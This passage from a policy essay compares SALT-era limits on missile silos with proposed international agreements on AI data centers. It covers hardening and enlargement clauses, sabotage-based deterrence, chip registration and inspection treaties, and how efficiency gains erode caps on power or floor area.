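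| New capacity | Banned | A party declares each new hall 30 days before breaking ground, and gives plans for any hall below ground |
| Conversion | No turning light or older launchers into heavy ones | A party declares 30 days ahead that it will install accelerators in a building it uses for something else |
| Concealment | No deliberate concealment that impedes verification | A party keeps power equipment, cooling equipment and excavations visible to the other's satellites |

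**Existing sites.** The hardest term to define here is the size threshold above which a data center must be listed. Scher and Thiergart consider covering all data centers above about 5 megawatts, but object that this would include hundreds or thousands of sites, some of which run classified government networks. A higher threshold would leave larger gaps, and even 5 megawatts would leave one. Developers are learning to train a single model across several data centers, so a government could split 100,000 H100s among 25 sites of 4,000 each. On Scher and Thiergart's power estimate, each site would draw just under 5 megawatts, so none would be listed. The agreement could count sites working on the same training run as one, but the other side would then need to know what the sites were doing.

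The parties would also have to define what counts as a single site, because large data centers often consist of several similar halls on one campus. START normally gave coordinates to the nearest minute, which is nearly two kilometers of latitude, and let a country ask for more detail if two nearby places looked alike. It also required diagrams of many facilities. Data center declarations would need more precise coordinates from the start, along with a map of each campus.

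A government would have a reason to exaggerate its existing capacity. If it listed a 100-megawatt site at 150 megawatts, it could later add 50 megawatts without appearing to expand. The baseline should therefore include only equipment in working order on the freeze date, not equipment the owner has planned or ordered. The freeze date should be the day of signature, as it effectively was in SALT I, because a later date would encourage both countries to rush to add capacity before it.

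**Unfinished sites.** SALT I never defined "active construction", and the phrase would be even less clear for a data center. Companies often build a campus in phases, so on the freeze date a site might have one working hall, one steel frame and an empty field with planning permission. Poured foundations are a reasonable test because a satellite can often see them. Under that test, the owner could finish the steel frame but would have to declare anything built in the field as new. The right to finish matters less than it did in 1972 because the agreement also permits new halls, so it would only spare the owner the 30 days' notice.

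A second definition would set when an unfinished data hall starts to count as capacity. START counted a new silo once the digging and concrete work were complete or 12 months after digging began, whichever came first. This meant a country could not avoid having a silo counted by leaving it unfinished. The same 12-month rule could apply to data halls, although a large one may take longer to build and would then count before it could do any computing.

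SALT I did not need to define hardening because it limited only the size of silos. The draft clause does need a definition, since it would leave hardening unrestricted but restrict other work. The simplest approach is to judge each project by how much capacity it adds to the site. A thicker wall adds none, but a second power line could be a spare or could feed more machines.

SALT II suggests a partial solution. The *SALT II Treaty* (1979, Federation of American Scientists copy) replaced the vague limit on "dimensions" with a 32 percent limit on increases in a silo's internal volume, which is about what a silo gains if it is made 15 percent wider at the same depth. A country could then make the outside as thick as it liked without using up its allowance. A limit on electrical supply would similarly allow data centers to be hardened, because walls and doors draw no power.

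The clause on enlargement should give a single number instead of repeating SALT I's "10–15 percent", and it should measure every increase from the original figure. Otherwise an owner could add 15 percent five times and double the site's size. SALT II dealt with this by defining "original" as a silo's internal dimensions on 26 May 1972 or on the day it became operational, whichever was later.

The 15 percent cap would limit less than it did in SALT I, because an owner who wanted to expand further could build another hall next door and declare it. But owners would still have to put large additions in separate halls, which the other side could look for, and could not slip them into an old building during protective work.

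**New capacity and conversion.** START allowed a country to report a new silo up to five days after it started digging. A data center agreement should require notice before digging starts, at least for underground halls, because the excavation may be the only stage at which a satellite can see how large the hall will be. START's stricter rule for heavy-missile silos would fit this case. A country that had to relocate one had to give the treaty's joint commission its reasons and plans before doing the work, according to START's agreed statements on the Federation of American Scientists website.

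The rule should also define "underground" to include a hall with earth piled over it and one in an old mine or tunnel, where no new digging would reveal the project. It should cover underground rooms that the owner describes as storage or offices, because the owner could fill them with accelerators later. Similarly, START forbade countries to convert silos that housed launch control centers into missile launchers. The Federation of American Scientists mentions a binding letter, attached to the treaty, that set out how to verify this.

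Conversion would be a bigger loophole for data centers than it was for missiles. A company could replace the ordinary servers in a large building with accelerators without changing the outside, so advance notice would depend mostly on honesty. Research sites should count too, even though SALT I left test launchers out of its freeze, because an AI research cluster may be the kind of site the other country most wants to know about.

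**Concealment.** SALT II made the 1972 ban on concealment more specific by forbidding shelters over silos if they impeded verification. A data center always has a roof, so the equivalent clause has to name what must stay in view, most obviously substations, generators, cooling equipment and open excavations. It should also specify how SALT I's exemption for existing construction practices would apply. Companies have always installed servers indoors, and an owner might argue that indoor generators were also an existing practice.

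SALT II let each country encrypt the data its missiles transmitted during tests, unless this impeded verification of the treaty. Under a similar rule, a data center's owner could keep its models, code and customers secret but would have to be open about its power use.

### A worked example: a 100-megawatt site

Suppose a government has listed a site with a total power supply of 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 80,000 to 100,000 H100s. The owner now wants to add a blast-resistant roof, bury the power feed and dig a new 40-megawatt hall.

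The owner could make the roof as strong as it liked without telling anyone, because a stronger roof adds no power and no room for accelerators. That would no longer hold if the owner raised the roof to fit another floor of machines. The owner would also have to keep the rooftop cooling units visible to satellites, whether on the roof or elsewhere. If the only safe place for them was under the new concrete, the right to harden would conflict with the ban on concealment, and the joint commission would have to resolve the conflict.

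An owner may freely bury the power feed if the new cable carries no more power than the old line. Any increase in supply to the existing halls falls under the cap, which limits them to 115 megawatts. But an analyst can roughly judge how much power an overhead line can carry, and can't do this once the line is buried. An owner could lay a cable rated for 200 megawatts in a trench that looked much the same from above. The agreement should therefore allow burial but require the owner to report the cable's rating and keep the substation uncovered.

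The owner would have to declare the new hall at least 30 days before digging, giving its coordinates, planned supply, planned accelerators and building plans. Making the hall smaller than 15 megawatts would not avoid this, because the 15 percent allowance applies only to halls already on the list. The new hall would join the list within 12 months of the start of digging, even if it was still empty. Once running, it would have its own baseline of 40 megawatts and could grow to 46. The whole site could then legally draw 161 megawatts.

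An outside observer would have trouble dividing that total between the old and new halls. If the halls shared a substation, an analyst might estimate that the site had a supply of 155 megawatts but could not tell whether the old halls were using 115 or 125. Separate meters would help, but someone would have to install and read them.

The owner can therefore do all three things, including the digging, which SALT I would have forbidden at a missile silo. The owner can also replace the chips, which is much less visible because nothing outside the building would need to change. At Scher and Thiergart's rate of improvement, chips three years newer would give the original halls about four times their computing capacity on the same 100 megawatts. The owner would have to report the higher figure in H100-equivalents at the next update, but no clause would limit it.

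## The case for leaving data centers exposed and the case for counting chips instead

The draft clauses let a government put as much concrete as it likes around a declared data center. Some writers on AI and security would object, because they want rival governments to be able to disable each other's most dangerous projects. Others would mostly ignore the concrete and send inspectors inside to find out where the chips are and what they are doing.

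### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known argument for keeping data centers vulnerable comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. A state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might dominate all the others, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore rather sabotage such a project than let it succeed, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to start one. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this condition mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

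Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) particularly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", which *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defines as fully autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. They think this is the most likely way for one country to get far ahead of the rest.

The sabotage would come in steps. Spies would first learn what a rival was building, and covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run, might follow. Open cyberattacks would come next, with missiles or bombs as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war.

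For the later steps to be credible, an attacker must be able to find the data center and damage it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centers in remote places, so that a strike on one would not kill people in a city. They also think that a government could not easily escape the threat by burying a data center, because doing so would be slow and expensive and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the largest sites give off so much heat that they are hard to bury.

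In case some government tries to fortify its data centers anyway, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest "formal understandings" that states will not do so. Their precedent is the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defenses, so they take a different lesson from SALT I than the one behind the draft clauses.

Someone who holds this view can approve of hardened silos and still oppose hardened data centers. A silo holds a weapon meant for retaliation, but a data center might hold the project that rivals fear, and protecting the building makes that project harder to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja make this distinction themselves, writing that nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation and MAIM on preemption.

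How much a right to harden would weaken MAIM depends on the kind of protection. Thick walls help against missiles, which are the last resort, but not against a hacker or a bribed engineer. Better computer security makes hacking harder but leaves a data center just as exposed to missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of ballistic attack, which would be dangerously unstable. The draft hardening clause covers only buildings, so on its own it would weaken the threat of missile attack, which MAIM's supporters least want to carry out. But the draft doesn't limit computer security, and a government that combined the two would leave its rivals little to threaten except its cities, economy or armed forces.

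### Objections and replies

Several critics doubt that governments could see enough of each other's work for MAIM to function. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that, unlike an unmistakable missile launch, AI improves in small steps, and a government could always take one more without clearly crossing a line. Even if a rival watched a data center being built, it might not be able to judge how dangerous the AI inside was.

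Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has yet used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. This reply answers the complaint about vague lines better than the one about visibility, because the government making the threat still has to notice when a rival crosses the line. Hendrycks and Khoja would improve visibility with location checks on chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centers, which brings their position close to that of people who would rather count chips.

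Critics also question whether the threat would change anyone's behavior. In a passage quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a state loses its AI program whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it may as well carry on. The paper also raises the concern that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early.

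Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might race regardless, but argue that it would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and that hardening its sites while refusing to negotiate would give others "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions. A rule modeled on SALT I would remove most of that confirmation, because everyone would have agreed that hardening was allowed.

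A third objection is that governments could deter the sabotage itself. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney outline an alternative strategy in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its AI projects and make their progress hard for rivals to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines. The draft clauses would permit the hardening in this strategy but forbid some of the secrecy.

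Some researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, favor more protection. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also expect a more resilient AI industry to help deter conflict. Their position is nearly the opposite of MAIM, and the choice between the two depends on evidence about how rivals react to protected sites.

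MAIM's supporters also think that burying a large data center is slow and costly, in which case a right to do it would change little. If it became practical, they would need governments to promise not to do it just when governments had most to gain from breaking the promise. In a comment below Wildeford and Delaney's essay, one defender of the theory acknowledges that technology may make AI projects less vulnerable and says that states should work to keep them vulnerable. The commenter suggests that states could agree to keep their computing centralized and disclose how much they have and what it is being used for.

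### Controlling chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, present a complete draft treaty based on counting chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and David Abecassis is one of the critics Hendrycks and Khoja reply to. They want to stop the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, and a technical body would run it day to day.

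The proposals focus on chips because frontier AI needs thousands of them and they are expensive, specialized and made by very few companies. The proposals' rules for buildings mostly serve to keep the chips where inspectors can reach them.

The treaty would limit the size of training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. Runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, would be illegal. Those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Many existing models already exceed the limit, and their owners or the public have copies, so the treaty would also forbid training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit.

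Under a separate threshold, any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. Chips count as a cluster if they are in the same place, are joined by fast links, or work together on the same task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because of how long illegal training would take on so few chips. Running efficiently, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone could therefore secretly do a small run that should have been monitored, but a prohibited one would be impractical. The draft data center clauses would miss a site with 4,000 H100s, which would fall just under their 5-megawatt threshold but could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days.

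Other proposals set much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give compute thresholds. Besides the treaty by Scher and colleagues, these are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025. Some limit computing speed, in FLOP per second, as well as the total compute for a training run. The table converts those speeds into H100-equivalents, at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each.

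| Proposal | Training run banned above | Training run licensed or monitored above | Computing speed banned above | Computing speed licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | No figure | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 10,000 H100-equivalents | About 100 H100-equivalents |
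| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 100,000 H100-equivalents | About 1,000 H100-equivalents |

The thresholds in the bans on training runs differ by a factor of 1,000. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need, and Scher and colleagues say they set their threshold low for that reason. Aguirre's cap on computing speed roughly equals the capacity of the 100-megawatt site in the worked example, before any expansion.

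Any fixed threshold also becomes less strict as AI methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Over five years, that is a factor of 243. Training that would take 16 H100s two years with today's methods could then take them about three days. The treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips, something the SALT I negotiators never attempted for missiles.

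### From the factory to the monitored site

Each country would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would list the type, number and location of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, and each country would update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body had certified their destruction, so an owner could not report working chips as broken and keep using them elsewhere.

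Large data centers could stay where they are, under their existing owners. Companies with smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, the treaty's drafters do not ask for remote sites. They expect that someone could shut down a data center in a violating country without much harm to people nearby.

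Monitors would follow each new chip through production, testing, sale and installation, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the factories need. They admit that China is developing its own supply chain.

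Monitors would then have to check what the installed chips were doing. The treaty mentions resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work to see whether the results match. If these measures did not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide this task into three problems. Governments must stop monitored sites from breaking the rules, bring all new chips into monitored sites and find any hidden existing chips. They expect governments to cope with the first two even if they need to control smaller clusters. Finding hidden chips is the weak point, because a smaller facility looks more like an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten considered only technical feasibility and left out law, commerce, sovereignty and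 how China and the United States would check each other's domestic enforcement.

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of checks on whether large-scale AI computing follows agreed rules. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips have done. Network taps could intercept data passing between chips, and sensors could measure a site's power use to check it against the work its owner had declared. The other three layers, which rely on people, are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and ordinary national intelligence. Each layer, if fully implemented, is meant to work on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

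That is still some way off. Baker and colleagues say that parties could probably get around the chip features, network taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress. Governments could start whistleblower programs and interviews sooner, but how well these work would depend on how loyal the people involved in a violation were and how well they could lie. The six layers are also designed for thousands of chips running for months, so they would not be enough to enforce a threshold of 16.

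### What hardening matters once inspectors are inside

A power meter on the main supply, a network tap and an inspector counting serial numbers all work equally well whether the roof is sheet metal or three meters of concrete. Hardening hinders monitoring by satellite, which shows only the outside of a building, but a government with inspectors inside doesn't depend on satellites. A bunker with two guarded doors might be easier to monitor than a sprawling campus, since inspectors could check everything that went in or out. The treaty's articles on data centers therefore require access for inspectors and set no limit on how strong a building can be.

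The walls could matter again if the inspectors had to leave. Scher and colleagues worry about "breakout", in which a country abandons the rules and tries to build superintelligence before anyone can stop it. They want chips gathered in one place partly because that makes them easier to disable, and the treaty would allow cyberattacks, seizure and, as a last resort, military action against a country that persisted. Like MAIM, that part of their plan depends on being able to reach the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point, but in a breakout the operator would be siding with the violator. The treaty mentions devices that would let the Executive Council switch chips off remotely. If those worked reliably, a hardened building would give a violator little protection, but Scher and colleagues think secure versions are probably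 two to five years away.

### The price of inspection

Inspection on this scale would require far more of governments than SALT I, which allowed no inspectors. Under the treaty by Scher and colleagues, a company planning a medium-sized training run would have to give the technical body supervised access to all its training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. They could not take away storage devices, but the technical body would pass on everything it learned to both governments. American and Chinese laboratories would thus be revealing their methods to each other's governments.

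Military and intelligence agencies would object even more strongly, since many of their computer centers probably exceed 16 H100s. At these sites, the treaty would use more automated checks and give foreigners less physical access, though its drafters recognize that other countries might find the exception unfair. Another weakness is that the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection of a suspected hidden site by consensus. Its initial members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory.

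Verification also carries domestic risks. Baker and colleagues warn that without proper limits it could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could misuse central control of computing and the tracking of researchers, though they think uncontrolled superintelligence would be a greater danger to freedom. They also say the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which would leave governments relying on outside observation for some time.

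### Where the three views part

Supporters of the SALT I pattern, of exposed data centers and of chip controls disagree on four questions. One is whether limiting the size of a site also limits what it can compute. The draft clauses cap electrical supply, on the assumption that this limits computing well enough. Supporters of chip controls want the hardware itself registered, while supporters of MAIM care less about the size of a data center than about whether AI is designing its own successor there.

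Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with Scher and colleagues about whether an outside observer can tell protective work from concealment. The SALT I pattern depends on observers being able to do this. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy fortification as a warning sign in itself, while Scher and colleagues would send inspectors inside.

All three proposals depend on detection, because nobody can inspect or sabotage a data center they have not found, but they differ on how to find one. The draft clauses rely mainly on satellites, MAIM on espionage, and the chip treaty on tracing hardware from the factory. Tracing does not account for chips that disappeared before it began.

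The last question is whether a right to harden data centers would make conflict less likely. It would help keep the peace if protection made an attack look pointless, because neither country would need to rush. But it could start a conflict if a rival became convinced that it had to strike before construction was finished.

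## Whether a limit on size limits what is inside

SALT I capped the size of silos because the Americans wanted to stop Soviet missiles from growing. As far as American intelligence could tell, the Soviet Union kept to the cap, but it fitted a much larger missile into its silos. The draft clauses for data centers could fail in a similar way, since they cap a site's electrical supply and newer chips do more computing with each watt.

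### What 15 percent could mean

A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume is proportional to its depth and to the square of its diameter. Making a silo 15 percent deeper adds 15 percent to its volume. Making it 15 percent wider adds about 32 percent (1.15² = 1.3225), and doing both adds about 52 percent (1.15³ ≈ 1.521).

The common understanding did not specify which dimensions its "10-15 percent" covered, so a country might have claimed the right to add anything from 10 to 52 percent to a silo's volume. Nixon does not seem to have considered this ambiguity when he discussed the figure in Moscow. He told Brezhnev that people "would understand 10% but not 30%", according to the record published by the Office of the Historian. Widening a silo by 15 percent without deepening it would have increased its volume by more than 30 percent.

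Paul Nitze, a member of the American negotiating team, gave the Senate a narrower reading in 1972. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical study from a conservative think tank, quotes his testimony. Nitze said the background to the negotiations made it clear that a country could use the 15 percent in only one dimension, or possibly in some combination of the two, but not in full for both. His reading rules out the 52 percent increase in volume, but still allows 15 percent if the country only deepens the silo or 32 percent if it only widens it. The study puts the increase at nearly 30 percent for either dimension, which is roughly right for diameter but nearly twice the true figure for depth.

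Kissinger was less sure than Nitze that the limit's meaning was settled. The minutes of a National Security Council (1975) meeting on 5 March show him telling President Gerald Ford that the two sides had never fully defined whether the limit applied in all directions or just one. Nitze's testimony is good evidence of what the Americans had intended, but the Soviet Union had not signed or initialed any document containing that interpretation.

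SALT II let each country increase a silo's internal volume by up to 32 percent, by widening it, deepening it or both, according to the treaty text at the American Presidency Project. A common understanding added that neither dimension could grow by more than the amount that would use the whole allowance, so a silo could become up to 14.9 percent wider or 32 percent deeper.

| Change to a silo | Increase in volume | Allowed by SALT II? |
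|---|---|---|
| 15 percent deeper | 15 percent | Yes |
| 15 percent wider | 32.25 percent | No, but only just over |
| 15 percent deeper and 15 percent wider | 52 percent | No |
| 10 percent wider and 9 percent deeper | 32 percent | Yes |
| 32 percent deeper | 32 percent | Yes |

The negotiators adopted something close to Nitze's reading, applied to the dimension that gave the larger result. They were more generous about depth than he had been, letting a country deepen a silo by twice the old percentage.

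### A larger missile in the same silo

By then, the missile that had caused most of the trouble, the Soviet SS-19, was already in service. In 1974 the Soviet Union began to replace some of its SS-11s, the largest light missiles of 1972, with SS-19s. The Heritage Foundation's 1978 study gives the volume of the SS-11 as 69 cubic meters and the SS-19 as about 100, an increase of 45 percent. *SALT I Revisited* (1979), also from the Heritage Foundation, puts the increase at more than 60 percent, which would make the SS-19 larger than 110 cubic meters. The SS-19 could also carry several independently targeted warheads.

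The silos had changed much less. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, told Ford that the silo was "the same". His colleague Carl Duckett added that in some cases the Soviets had made it 15 percent deeper, but the diameter was smaller, so the volume was less. The 1978 study, although hostile to the agreement, reported that American intelligence had found no silos enlarged beyond the limit.

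Extra depth cannot account for most of the missile's growth. If the Soviets had made a silo 15 percent deeper and kept its width the same, a missile 45 percent larger would still have to fill a share of the shaft about 26 percent greater than before (1.45 / 1.15 ≈ 1.26). Kissinger described this to Ford as better use of the existing space.

The launch method partly determines how much of a silo a missile can fill. In a hot launch, the engines fire inside the silo, and the exhaust needs room to escape around the missile. In a cold launch, compressed gas pushes the missile out before the engines ignite above the ground, so the missile can fit more tightly. Colin Gray, a defense analyst quoted in the 1978 study, estimated that cold launch could increase a silo's usable diameter by up to 50 percent. A missile 50 percent wider and of the same length would have 2.25 times the volume, without any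 enlargement of the silo. Gray thought that cold launch and the permitted enlargement together left no meaningful restraint on the size of "light" missiles.

The SS-19 did not use cold launch, as Gray acknowledged. Military Periscope, a reference service on weapons, lists hot launch as the feature that set the SS-19 apart from the SS-17 and SS-18, two other Soviet missiles of its generation. The SS-19 sat in the silo inside a canister that gave some protection against damage from the launch, and the canister may have let the designers leave less empty space around the missile. If so, the cap had at least two weaknesses, because a country could change either the launch method or how it packed the shaft.

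In 1975, Kissinger recalled that Brezhnev had indignantly denied in several meetings that the Soviet Union was enlarging its silos. Kissinger said Brezhnev had ruled out every method except digging deeper, which the Soviets then used.

### Why the larger missile was legal

The ban on converting silos for heavy missiles did not cover the SS-19, because the two sides had never agreed on what "heavy" meant. According to *SALT I Revisited*, the Americans had proposed a dividing line of 79 cubic meters, which the SS-19 would have far exceeded. The Soviets replied that both sides could already tell heavy missiles from light ones.

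Nixon's attempt in Moscow to limit the missiles as well as the silos also failed. In a conversation published by the Office of the Historian, Kissinger told Gromyko and Smirnov on 25 May, the day before the signing, that the Americans had "not insisted on the volume limitation". The Americans had given up the limit on missile volume in exchange for progress on limiting silo size.

The next day the American delegation tried to recover some of this ground by stating unilaterally that it would treat any missile "significantly" larger than the SS-11 as heavy. The Soviet delegation made clear that it disagreed. Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, later assured Senator Henry Jackson in writing that the Soviets could increase the volume of their light missiles by only about 30 percent. As Kissinger told Ford, Laird's assurance did not bind the Soviet Union either.

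Kissinger concluded that what the Soviets were doing was legal. James Schlesinger, who had become secretary of defense, agreed that they had broken only the American statement. He said such statements "make you feel good, but not much else." He also found it ironic that the United States, which had accepted its own statement, might violate it by building a larger missile, while the Soviet Union, which had rejected it, could build what it liked. This mattered because the United States was developing a large missile, the MX, and Kissinger thought American silos had even more unused space than Soviet ones.

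The Carter administration reached the same legal conclusion. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) includes a report in which the State Department said the SS-19's size did not violate the agreement. The United States had raised the matter with the Soviets in early 1975 to stress how important it considered the distinction between light and heavy missiles. The two sides then put off further discussion in the Standing Consultative Commission because they were negotiating a definition for SALT II.

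Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner on that body, told the senators that unilateral statements could not bind the Soviet Union. Members of Congress had once asked him whether the SS-19 at least violated the agreement "as presented to Congress". He thought officials could explain the agreement's wording to Congress but could not change its meaning. He called the "spirit of the agreement" an American invention that meant little to the Soviets.

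The 1978 study accepted that the new Soviet missiles complied with the letter of SALT I, but argued that American policymakers had wrongly assumed that a limit on silos would regulate the missiles inside. *SALT I Revisited* called missile volume "the real crux of the matter" and said the silo rule had done nothing to prevent its growth. The critics were right about this. Although the State Department could show that the Soviets had kept their promises, it could not show that those promises had achieved what Nixon wanted.

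The Soviets had a similar complaint about the Americans, who were putting multiple warheads on missiles in existing Minuteman silos. In a later conversation with Kissinger, published by the Office of the Historian, Brezhnev said the United States was ahead in multiple warheads and that national means of detection could not control them. He assumed the Americans had more than they admitted.

Americans could also only guess why the Soviet Union was putting larger and more numerous warheads in its silos, and many came to fear that these would soon be able to destroy most US silos in a first strike. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes how this fear helped launch the United States' own modernization program, including the MX missile. Senior Soviet officers interviewed after the Cold War supported the view that their country had not sought a first-strike capability. They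 had reasons to present their plans as defensive, so their testimony does not settle the matter. But the United States reacted to what the missiles could do, and a rival might react in the same way to a data center whose computing capacity grew tenfold.

### Limiting the missile itself

SALT II kept a limit on silos and added limits on the missiles. Fred Iklé, the director of the US arms control agency, told the 1975 meeting that the Americans were trying to define heavy missiles by throw-weight. Kissinger replied that the Soviets would never accept this. By July the Soviets had agreed in principle to a definition and proposed a missile's gross weight as the measure, according to a paper in the Ford Library's *NSC Meeting, 7/25/1975* (1975). American defense officials still preferred throw-weight.

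The final treaty counted a missile as heavy if either its launch-weight or its throw-weight exceeded that of the heaviest light missile then deployed, which the two sides agreed was the SS-19. The United States thus accepted as "light" a missile that would have been heavy under its 1972 statement, in return for a promise that no later light missile would be heavier. The treaty also forbade either country to put more warheads on an existing type of ICBM than it had already tested on that type.

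These limits came closer to what worried each side but were harder to check, because each side had to estimate throw-weight and warhead numbers largely by watching the other's test flights. Graybeal expected discussions of telemetry, the data that missiles transmit during tests, to become one of the most sensitive parts of monitoring SALT II. To discuss a suspected violation, the United States might have to reveal which signals it was collecting and how well it understood them.

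### Ten times the computing in the same building

William Clements, the deputy secretary of defense, warned Ford that volume would be a poor measure of capability in the long run because engineers kept fitting more into less space. His warning applies even more strongly to data centers. At the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, about 1.6 times more computing per watt each year, the computing available from a fixed power supply would double roughly every 18 months.

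| Years after the freeze date | Computing on the original power supply, if the owner installs the newest chips |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 4.1 times |
| 4 | 6.6 times |
| 5 | 10.5 times |

After five years, a 100-megawatt site that started with 100,000 H100s could have the computing capacity of more than a million of them. If the owner also used the 15 percent extra power that the draft clauses allow, the site's capacity would be 12 times what it was at the start. By comparison, the SS-19 was about one and a half times the size of the missile it replaced.

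Few owners would replace every chip at once, so 10.5 is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. If an owner replaced a fifth of the site each year with that year's chips, the average after five years would be about five times the original capacity. The result also depends heavily on the rate. At 1.4 times a year, full replacement would increase computing by a factor of 5.4, and at 1.8 times a year by a factor of 19. Even at the lowest of these figures, a 15 percent cap on size would do little to limit computing capacity.

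A data center may also have the equivalent of empty space in a silo. If half of a site's power goes to ordinary servers, the owner could double the site's AI computing without using more electricity by replacing them with accelerators of the same generation as those already there. More efficient cooling would also leave more power for the machines. If cooling and other overheads used 30 megawatts of a 100-megawatt supply and the owner cut this to 10, the machines could draw 90 megawatts instead of 70, or 29 percent more.

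### What different caps would miss

Each possible cap leaves the owner some way to increase what the site can do. Caps that are easier to check from outside generally allow larger increases.

| Cap | What the owner could still do | What an observer could check from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | Pack the racks more densely, bring in more power, install newer chips | The size of the roof |
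| Electrical supply | Install newer chips, replace ordinary servers with accelerators, improve the cooling | Power lines, substations and visible generators |
| Number of accelerators | Replace each chip with a more powerful one | Very little |
| Total capacity in H100-equivalents | Use more efficient training methods, or combine the site with others | Very little |

A cap on floor area has the same flaw as the cap on silo dimensions, and the flaw is larger. If an owner doubled the power used in each square meter and installed chips five years newer, the same floor could hold 21 times as much computing. A cap on electrical supply would stop the owner from doubling the power but not from installing newer chips.

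A cap on the number of accelerators would stop an owner from replacing ordinary servers with accelerators, which a cap on electric power would not, but the owner could still swap old chips for better ones. A cap on total computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, would cover both changes. It comes closest to SALT II's limits on throw-weight, but it would also require the most trust in the owner or the most access to the data center.

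Even with a perfect count of the chips, what they could achieve would grow because training methods keep improving. A site whose hardware never changed could therefore train much more capable models at the end of an agreement than at the beginning. A limit on one site would also not cover training runs spread over several sites.

Scher and Thiergart also discuss limiting how chips can be used. Inspectors could divide a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry the text that a finished model produces, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would have to enter the building but would not need to see the owner's code.

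### The case for capping power anyway

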